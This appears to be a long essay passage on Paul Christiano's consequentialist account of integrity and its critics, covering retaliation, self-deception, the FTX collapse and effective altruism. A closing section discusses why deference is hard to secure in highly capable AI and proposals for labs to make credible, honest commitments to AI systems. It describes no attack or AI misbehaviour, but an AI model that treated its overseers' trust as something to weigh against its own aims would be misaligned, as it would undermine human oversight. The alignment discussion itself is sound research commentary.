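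Of the two standards that permit lying, meta-honesty seems better for everyday use, because a friend can ask you in advance when you would lie, whereas under Christiano's rule you weigh each lie privately.

### Being straightforward

Christiano promises not to use complicated reasoning to argue that cheating you is consistent with integrity. He says he will be straightforward, which he thinks is basically what the complicated reasoning would recommend if he did it properly. When he deals with you, he interprets integrity the way he would want you to think he does. By that test, his rule doesn't allow anything you might suspect he left out of the essay because it would make him look bad.

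The rule doesn't require a straightforward person to spell out every exception. The commenter who raised the assurance "I'll be there for you whatever happens" pointed out that nearly everyone would turn in a friend who was a serial killer and meant to go on killing. He asked whether a straightforward person should therefore offer support only until it seems likely to cost more than five years of healthy life. Christiano replied that his rule "clearly doesn't recommend anything like this". If your friend had always known that you would report her for murder, she would probably have valued your assurance just as much, because she never took it to cover murder. But she would have felt deceived if she had learned that you would drop her when she became ill. Answering "Fine" to "How are you?" is straightforward in the same way, if the person asking only wants to say hello.

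It is hard to know what people will understand. Yudkowsky borrows the economist Robin Hanson's idea that we treat our own norms as obvious and assume everyone shares them. He also cites *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants. People who had to choose between telling a kind lie and leaving something out often thought the omission was more ethical, while the recipients often thought the lie was. Those results are evidence against the wizard's code as a way of earning trust. They also mean that Christiano has to ask what the listener would think if she knew, because his own sense of what is honest may be a poor guide.

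Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defines integrity differently from Christiano, as "acting in accordance with your stated beliefs" (*Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, 2019). A man who announces that he breaks promises whenever it suits him, and then does, has integrity by this definition. Under Christiano's rule, he would still have to count the harm his unreliability does. Similarly, if you have never said anything about other people's letters, you can read one left on a colleague's desk without contradicting a stated belief, but Christiano's rule requires you to consider what she would have done if she had known you would read it.

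Habryka values integrity partly because it makes him work out what really motivates him. If he professes principles that don't match his motives, he will eventually act against them. He also warns that if people punish you whenever you depart from principles you used to hold, you will cling to those principles even after the evidence shows they are wrong. Christiano's rule has less of this problem because it binds him to what he has said only where someone relied on it.

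### Speaking ill of someone who isn't there

Christiano has trouble being mean even when he thinks he should be, and he says he defined integrity precisely in part to get over this. When a reader asked for an example, he described wanting to say something mean about a person who won't hear it, something he wouldn't say to their face. He generally finds this hard, but he thinks it is all right if the person would be fine with knowing that he says that kind of thing in those conditions.

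Suppose a colleague tells endless stories, and you complain about the stories to your partner at home. She would be hurt to hear the complaint itself. But she probably assumes that people grumble about their colleagues at home, and may do it herself, so knowing that you do it too would hardly change how she treats you. If grumbling does you 3 units of good and her knowing that you grumble would do 1 unit of harm, you can go ahead. Repeating the complaint to her boss is different, because if she had known you would do that, she might have avoided you from the start, which would do 20 units of harm.

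The rule permits a remark about someone if they would be fine with knowing you make it, but it sometimes permits remarks they would object to. For example, a violent man would not be fine with knowing that you warn his new girlfriends about him. You should probably warn them anyway, because the harm you prevent is much greater than the value of his good opinion.

### Retaliation

The rule can recommend revenge as well as kindness, because if people had known you would retaliate, they might have left you alone. In 2016 Christiano wrote that he was hesitant to be vengeful, but that if someone wronged him because they expected no bad consequences for themselves, he was willing to do "malicious things that have no direct good consequences for me". He was only really keen on this when the wrong was also socially inefficient, meaning that others lost more by it than the wrongdoer gained.

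Suppose you gain 10 by cheating him and he loses 40. If he retaliates, he loses another 15 and you lose 20. If he pretends you foresaw his response, he counts the 40 he would have saved by deterring you and subtracts the 15, so retaliating gains him 25. As with Latvia, the answer depends on whether you could really have foreseen his response. Let d be the chance that a policy of retaliating deters you. With the policy he expects to lose 55 × (1 − d), and without it he loses 40, so he needs d to be above 15/55, or about 27%. If he also counts your gains and losses, as a utilitarian would, the cheating loses 30 overall and the retaliation another 35, so d must be above 35/65, or about 54%.

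He may also be wrong about what happened. If you misread the agreement and thought you were keeping it, no threat would have changed your behaviour, so d is zero. Another commenter, a leadership coach, objected that people who take revenge usually act on irrational feelings and don't check the facts carefully.

About six years after the essay, Christiano wrote that he had become more hesitant about retaliation and was now mostly unwilling to do malicious things of this kind unless people had opted in, for example by agreeing to a contract or putting down a deposit. A reader asked what had changed his mind, but the thread contains no reply.

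The restriction makes sense given the numbers above. A tenant who puts down a deposit of 500 knows what will happen if she wrecks the flat, so the threat is likely to deter her. She has also agreed in advance on what counts as damage. If the landlord keeps the 500, he gains what she loses, whereas ordinary revenge leaves both people worse off. The restriction still allows Alice to end her friendship with Bob after he cheats her, because she does that to protect herself.

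### Neighbours you should not want to please

Hoffman endorsed something similar to Christiano's rule but thought it solved only part of the problem. He found Immanuel Kant's claim that you must not lie even to a murderer who comes to your door looking for someone in your house more defensible than most people do, because training a habit is more efficient than judging each act. If the people around you are mostly friendly, he thought, it is better to become someone whose first thought is to inform them accurately. When the murderer comes, such a person might slam the door, shout or fight. She can lie if she thinks of a lie, but she shouldn't try to become someone who lies easily.

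Hoffman thinks the case changes if Anne Frank's family is in your attic and the Nazis are at the door. Kant's murderer is an outlaw in a society worth cooperating with, but the Nazis were the government, and you might want to withhold cooperation in many ways from a society like that. Hoffman asked Christiano how his rule would handle this case. If you imagine that everyone knows what kind of person hides the Franks, your neighbours' disapproval seems to count as a reason not to hide them.

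Christiano replied that you only have to imagine your neighbours learning that you would behave subversively if you were a dissident or had drastically different views about what is good. They don't learn that you actually are a dissident. A loyal Nazi might accept that you would behave this way, since he would presumably do the same under a government he hated.

Hoffman answered that under Nazi rule you would be in danger if people believed even this about you. The Nazis disliked freethinkers, including those who mostly agreed with them, and many conformist groups punish members who stop to think before going along. Yudkowsky tells a story that supports Hoffman's point. In it, a Gestapo officer who knows about meta-honesty asks Yudkowsky whether he would lie about hiding Jews. Yudkowsky says he would lie to assassins if he were hiding the Führer, an answer much like Christiano's conditional.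 The officer compliments him on his quick tongue, then sends men to search the attic.

Hoffman's wider charge is that a theory of integrity based on what others would think is "too leaky to stand up to implied peer pressure". A group can press you into almost anything by declaring it a sign of good character. When a family's lives are at stake, the rule will probably still tell you to hide them, because their lives outweigh a great deal of disapproval. The problem is clearer when less is at stake. Suppose your town is boycotting a Jewish shop, and buying your bread there does 5 units of good. If you have 100 neighbours and each one's trust is worth 1 unit to you, the rule tells you to join the boycott, though with only three such neighbours it would tell you to buy the bread. A plain consequentialist could shop by the back door without losing their trust, but the rule makes you count the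 neighbours' reaction as if they had seen you.

Hoffman thinks the neighbours' disappointment may matter practically, since they can report you, but should carry no moral weight, or almost none. He suspects the answer is to separate the cooperative parts of a relationship, where you are trying to reveal information, from the adversarial parts, where you are trying to conceal it. This is different from separating allies from enemies, because enemies also cooperate when they keep lines of communication open for a surrender. Armies treat spies differently from soldiers for the same reason. Hoffman doubts that anyone can calculate on the spot which kind of situation they are in, so he would rather rely on principles that follow the regular patterns of social life.

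Christiano also describes a kind of integrity that doesn't depend on your surroundings. Some of his friends feared becoming isolated if they didn't live up to the expectations of the effective altruism or rationality communities. He wanted them to know that he would still be their friend if everyone else abandoned them.

Christiano's essay contains a partial defence, as he says he will be someone you are glad to have dealt with "to the extent I want to interact with you". He could say that he doesn't want to deal with Nazis. But he would then have to decide whose trust is worth having, and his rule includes no test for that. Habryka, who does discuss this choice, thinks many well-meaning organisations go wrong by trying to answer to "the public". He thinks it is better to pick a small group to judge your actions closely, as long as outsiders can see how they do it. If the group is too small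 or too much like you, it will miss your inconsistencies. Hoffman's objection is a good reason to add some such restriction to Christiano's rule, which as written refers to "everyone".

### Lying to yourself

Someone who avoids lying can still mislead people by believing something false. Twelve days after the integrity essay, Christiano published *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (2016), where he argued that many biases come from a strong wish to look good combined with a limited ability to lie. In his example, which Hoffman quotes, he is due to meet you at noon, loses track of time, leaves ten minutes late and sends you a new estimated arrival time. In his experience, people's estimates are consistently too optimistic, even when they know about the bias.

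Suppose he then arrives at 12:10. If he had told you 12:05, you would blame five minutes of the delay on his own error and five on bad luck on the way, but if he had told you 12:10, you would blame all ten on his error. So he would like you to believe 12:05, and since he won't lie to you, he has an incentive to believe it himself.

Under the integrity rule, Christiano gains nothing by deliberately taking five minutes off his estimates, because if you knew he did this, you would add them back. But the rule doesn't correct a mistaken estimate of 12:05 that he sincerely believes. His other uses of the rule have the same weakness, because he has to judge for himself what other people would have thought, and he wants the answer to favor him.

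Hoffman disagreed, citing his own experience. He used to underestimate how late he would be, which annoyed him so much that he changed how he made the estimate. He now imagines a calm version of himself carrying out the current plan and notes when that person arrives. Although he is probably still a little too optimistic, he often arrives before the time he gave, which he says should be impossible on Christiano's account. He thinks his old mistakes came from wanting to be on time, a desire that helps when looking for a shortcut but distorts the estimate. He compares the remedy to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which has separate components for suggesting moves and judging positions, so that a preference for a move doesn't distort the judgement of where it leads.

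Research gives some support to both Christiano's view and Hoffman's. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argued that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own falsehoods don't show the signs of conscious lying, and added that it can reduce retribution. This is close to Christiano's view, but a theory about evolution doesn't explain why a particular person says 12:05. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not other people's. When predicting their own, people focused on their plan for the task and neglected how similar tasks had gone before. This could produce optimistic arrival times even with nobody to impress, and it fits Hoffman's remedy fairly well.

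Hoffman's success suggests that people can resist the incentive to deceive themselves. It doesn't refute Christiano, since the incentive can exist even when someone resists it. Hoffman agrees with Christiano that you can't be honest with others if your wish to look good has distorted your private estimates.

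## How effective altruists and AI safety researchers have used the essay

One commenter complained that *Integrity for consequentialists* had too little to do with effective altruism for a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It never mentioned charity, careers, poverty, animals or existential risk. A second commenter thought effective altruism and consequentialism were so closely linked that the connection needed no explanation. A third found the essay useful but wished Christiano had pointed out that effective altruism is not a type of consequentialism.

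People in the movement kept citing the essay anyway. A list of links under one online copy has 35 entries, including reposts, dating from December 2016 to a LessWrong comment of 12 May 2026. Twenty are from 2022 and 2023. The list overstates the essay's influence, since one entry is a collection of good old Forum posts and another is a comment quoting someone else's sentence that contains the link. A handful of writers did more with the argument than link to it.

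### Reacting to manipulation

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about effective altruism, borrowed the essay's argument about detection in June 2022, when he warned effective altruists against planning how to get someone to say yes or how to seem impressive. People often notice when someone is steering them, and he thought they are often right to hold it against that person. He didn't object to planning how to explain something clearly or how to make someone comfortable.

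Part of the reaction is a sensible reading of the evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each take 12 subjects. You happen to see that Alice got a B+ in chemistry, and Bob boasts of an A- in history. Alice may well be the better student, because Bob has probably picked his best grade. The effect can be large. If a student's 12 marks are spread evenly between 0 and 100, they average about 50, but the best will be about 92.

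Cotton-Barratt thought you should also mark Bob down a little further, so that this sort of boasting doesn't benefit him. He cited Christiano's point that your reaction when you notice manipulation has to make up for the times you didn't notice it. But he didn't think the extra penalty needed to be very big, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's point when the manipulator is skilful and you rarely notice.

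### Integrity held only for its results

Cotton-Barratt also helped write a more critical response in August 2022, *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*. A side constraint is a limit on what you may do to achieve your goals, such as a ban on murder.

It describes two equally good surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant, where killing one healthy patient could save several others. Andrew would never do it, because he finds murder abhorrent and almost unthinkable. Bob would never do it either, but only because people might find out, which would be bad for him and for the reputation of consequentialism. The authors think most people would feel more comfortable with Andrew. He would have to abandon the whole basis of his morality to kill a patient, while Bob would only have to misjudge the risk of discovery or correctly see that there was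 none.

The difference can matter even if Bob is a slightly better surgeon. If 1% of his patients die in surgery and 1.1% of Andrew's do, Andrew is still the safer choice as long as you think there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that Bob will find a reason to kill you.

A surgeon who followed Christiano's rule would be safer than Bob. He would take into account that his patients would have gone elsewhere had they known he might kill them, however well he could hide it. The paper therefore allows that "maybe" Christiano's essay solves the problem, but it suggests that someone who values integrity only for its results might later come across an argument against having it in this particular case. Christiano's own exceptions give this some support. When guessing numbers or facing an invasion, he drops the pretence that others knew what he would do, and a patient can't be sure what other exceptions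 a surgeon would make.

The authors suggest that a consequentialist could value integrity for its own sake and let most of the other constraints follow from that. In practice, this probably means embracing common-sense moral feelings, or at least not overriding them. This change in values has to be nearly irrevocable, because otherwise people will suspect that a good enough argument could undo it. It is worth making only if the trust gained outweighs the good given up when the constraint rules out the best action.

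One commenter asked why a consequentialist wouldn't simply pretend to have constraints. The reply was that people discuss their moral views openly and read each other well enough to get at least weak evidence of who is trustworthy. Another commenter complained that Christiano explained neither how to adopt constraints irrevocably nor how to prove you had done so. He suggested that real anger at a lie might be harder to fake than calculated disapproval. Somebody else pointed out that a consequentialist may be just as angry about the harm the lie does, and compared the proposal to Pascal's wager, in which you can see that believing in God would benefit you and still be unable to believe. I think this is less difficult than it looks, since most people already dislike lying and only have to stop arguing themselves out of that dislike.

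Christiano has moved some way in this direction. In his comment from about 2022, where he also expressed more hesitation about retaliation, he said he had once judged principles like his only on consequentialist grounds. He had since become more sympathetic to other moral intuitions and norms, and thought his attempts to "shoehorn them into a consequentialist justification" had involved some motivated reasoning and philosophical error. He still broadly endorsed the essay and called acting with integrity "an unusually robust ethical conclusion", though he had less conviction about everything in this area.

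That is a large concession from someone who wrote the essay for people going "all-in on consequentialism", but it should make him easier to trust. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a clever argument will one day persuade him to give up his consequentialist reasons for honesty, and a 10% chance that one will persuade him to give up his attachment to honesty itself. If the two are independent, the chance that he loses both is only 1%.

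### After FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known effective altruist in business. It went bankrupt in November 2022 after its leaders used customers' deposits to prop up his trading firm, Alameda Research, and more than a million people lost money.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published his conclusions in March 2023. He thought a focus on consequences weakens the bright lines around moral norms, because it leaves any norm open to question and makes a small violation seem less bad. He wanted simple rules because people deceive themselves, especially when they think the stakes are huge. One rule was never to do something that seems clearly wrong to common sense, even if you think it could do a lot of good. He also wanted brighter lines around honesty and integrity, but wasn't sure how to define them. He mentioned two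 pieces he had found helpful, apparently including Christiano's essay.

"Integrity for consequentialists" is an odd place to look for bright lines, since Christiano weighs his word against other considerations. But his rule, applied carefully, gives a clear answer about FTX. Customers would have kept their money elsewhere if they had known that the company would spend their deposits. In a simple tally, Bankman-Fried could set that loss against the good he hoped to do, and a high enough estimate of the good would outweigh it. But comparing policies would rule out spending the deposits however much good he expected to do, because a company known to spend deposits would have had none to spend. You could work this out once and then follow a firm rule against spending money you were given to keep safe, which is closer to what Todd wanted.

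Scott Alexander had similar trouble with definitions in Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), which discusses firm rules without using Christiano's essay. He asks whether he may exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog to attract donations. He thinks not, but a rule against being the first to break a working norm would allow it, because there is no working norm against mild misinformation online. He settles on not doing what would be bad if everybody did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that people who keep it lose to opponents who don't. He then can't decide how much they must be losing for the exception to apply. Christiano's rule handles the charity case more easily, since readers who knew that Alexander exaggerated would discount his recommendations. But it adds little to the dispute that prompted Alexander's essay, which is whether people worried about AI may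 help the least irresponsible AI companies. People who take jobs at those companies usually do so openly, so pretending that others know about the decision doesn't change its consequences.

The philosopher William MacAskill introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism. Just after FTX collapsed, he wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he would think through what should change. Seventeen months later, in *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) linked to Christiano's essay to support one claim, that there are very strong consequentialist reasons for acting with integrity. He added that utilitarianism is only one plausible moral view among many, so people should respect common-sense prohibitions for other reasons too.

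MacAskill also thought effective altruists should now be stricter than other people, because outsiders trust them less. For example, if everyone else drives at 35 in a 30 zone, effective altruists should drive at 30. One commenter replied that Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60, and that the movement needed people with the courage to stop him.

Other commenters disagreed about whether consequentialist reasoning had caused the fraud. Ryan Carey thought it had contributed. He said that most of FTX's leaders were effective altruists, and that about a decade earlier Bankman-Fried had argued online that stealing was not wrong in principle. He asked why such a tiny movement had produced more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That share depends heavily on one enormous case. MacAskill gave more weight to how FTX was run, without a functioning board, a risk department or a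 chief financial officer.

Christiano's argument depends on how well people can read one another, and MacAskill's account is also evidence about this. Four people took part in the fraud, and MacAskill had heard misgivings about only one of them, Bankman-Fried. Everyone who told him about Nishad Singh, another of the four, said Singh seemed kind, thoughtful and honest. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of FTX defaulting on any customer funds that year at 1.3%.

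Reputation did little better. Several people who had left Alameda in 2018 described Bankman-Fried to MacAskill as reckless. When FTX became hugely successful, some of them decided they had been wrong about him. In November 2021, another person estimated a 10% chance each year of customers losing their money, though he was thinking of hacks and bad investments. He passed several concerns on to somebody and later found that this person had forgotten most of them.

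This suggests that *s*, the share of other people's trust that depends on what you will actually do, can be quite low when you are rich and successful. Someone in that position benefits less from being trustworthy than Christiano's argument implies, at least until people find out. This strengthens the case for checks that don't rely on judging character. Todd, who had previously treated effective altruists as more trustworthy than average, drew the same conclusion and now favoured cooperating with people by default while checking up on them.

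### When one side is far more capable

Christiano and his neighbours can do each other about as much good or harm. In July 2022, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what morality looks like when people have unequal power to help or harm each other. He distinguished three ways of being altruistic towards someone: caring about how well their life goes (care), about their ability to achieve their own goals (cooperation), or about obeying them (deference).

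| Attitude | Whom it mainly suits | What it becomes if taken to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Those much less capable than you, such as animals and infants, and future people | Gathering resources, then turning them into happy lives |
| Cooperation | People about as capable as you | A central institution that balances everyone's preferences |
| Deference | Trustworthy people or groups much more capable than you | A highly capable AI that does what its users intend |

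Ngo treats honesty and fairness as part of cooperation. He thinks that caring about your equals is not enough to avoid conflict with them, because they want things besides their own welfare, may disagree with you about what their welfare is, and can't fully trust your motives. He says cooperation can be rational even for a selfish person, and seems to cite Christiano's essay for this. But he thinks it is hard to reason your way to reliable cooperation without cooperative instincts, especially with causal decision theory. He finds it easier with functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that accounts for the logical connection between your choices and those of people who reason like you.

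Cooperation makes less sense with someone far less capable. Their thinking may be too simple for a real agreement, and you may be able to choose what they want. You also have less incentive to cooperate, because their help is worth less and they are less likely to sense a change of mind. In the example from *Translucent Players*, cooperating was worthwhile if the other player had more than a 25% chance of sensing such a change. If her help were worth 12 instead of 40, that chance would have to be above 83%.

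A very capable AI might stand in this relation to us. Ngo suggests that deference is unnatural in an agent much more capable than those around it, and that this is one way to see why it is hard to build AI that reliably does what people intend. We also can't rely on the AI having Christiano's reasons for integrity. It helps that a company can test many copies of its AI and look inside it, which nobody can do to a neighbour. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors left open which AI systems their argument would apply to.

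Christiano raised the opposite question of what we owe to AI systems. In his retrospective comment he wrote that consequentialist arguments for ordinary morality help in unusual cases like this one, and that he was more convinced by them partly because of evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that your choices are evidence about the choices of distant beings who reason as you do, even if their values differ from yours. Suppose you give up 10 units of what you value to do 30 units of good by one such being's standards, and that your doing so is evidence that makes it 40 percentage points more likely that it does the same for you. Your expected gain is 12 units, more than the 10 you gave up. Christiano doesn't spell out what this implies for AI systems. One possibility is that treating weaker minds well is evidence that stronger minds elsewhere do so too.

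Other researchers have studied whether AI systems could trust promises from us, without citing Christiano. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden points out that people control what an AI sees and remembers and routinely lie to it in tests, so it has good reason to doubt any offer. He proposes that companies never deceive AIs about deals, choose a special string of text and never lie where it appears, and compensate AIs that are harmed by helping the companies. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these proposals into rules a company could adopt. Each quarter, a compliance officer would review every use of the special tags. For now, the company would state that it intends to pay compensation but would not firmly commit to it.

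Both proposals leave companies free to lie in many other tests, so they are much less demanding than Christiano's rule. But Finnveden wants a policy simple enough for an AI to infer from weak evidence. A firm rule about marked text suits that purpose better than a promise to weigh each lie carefully.
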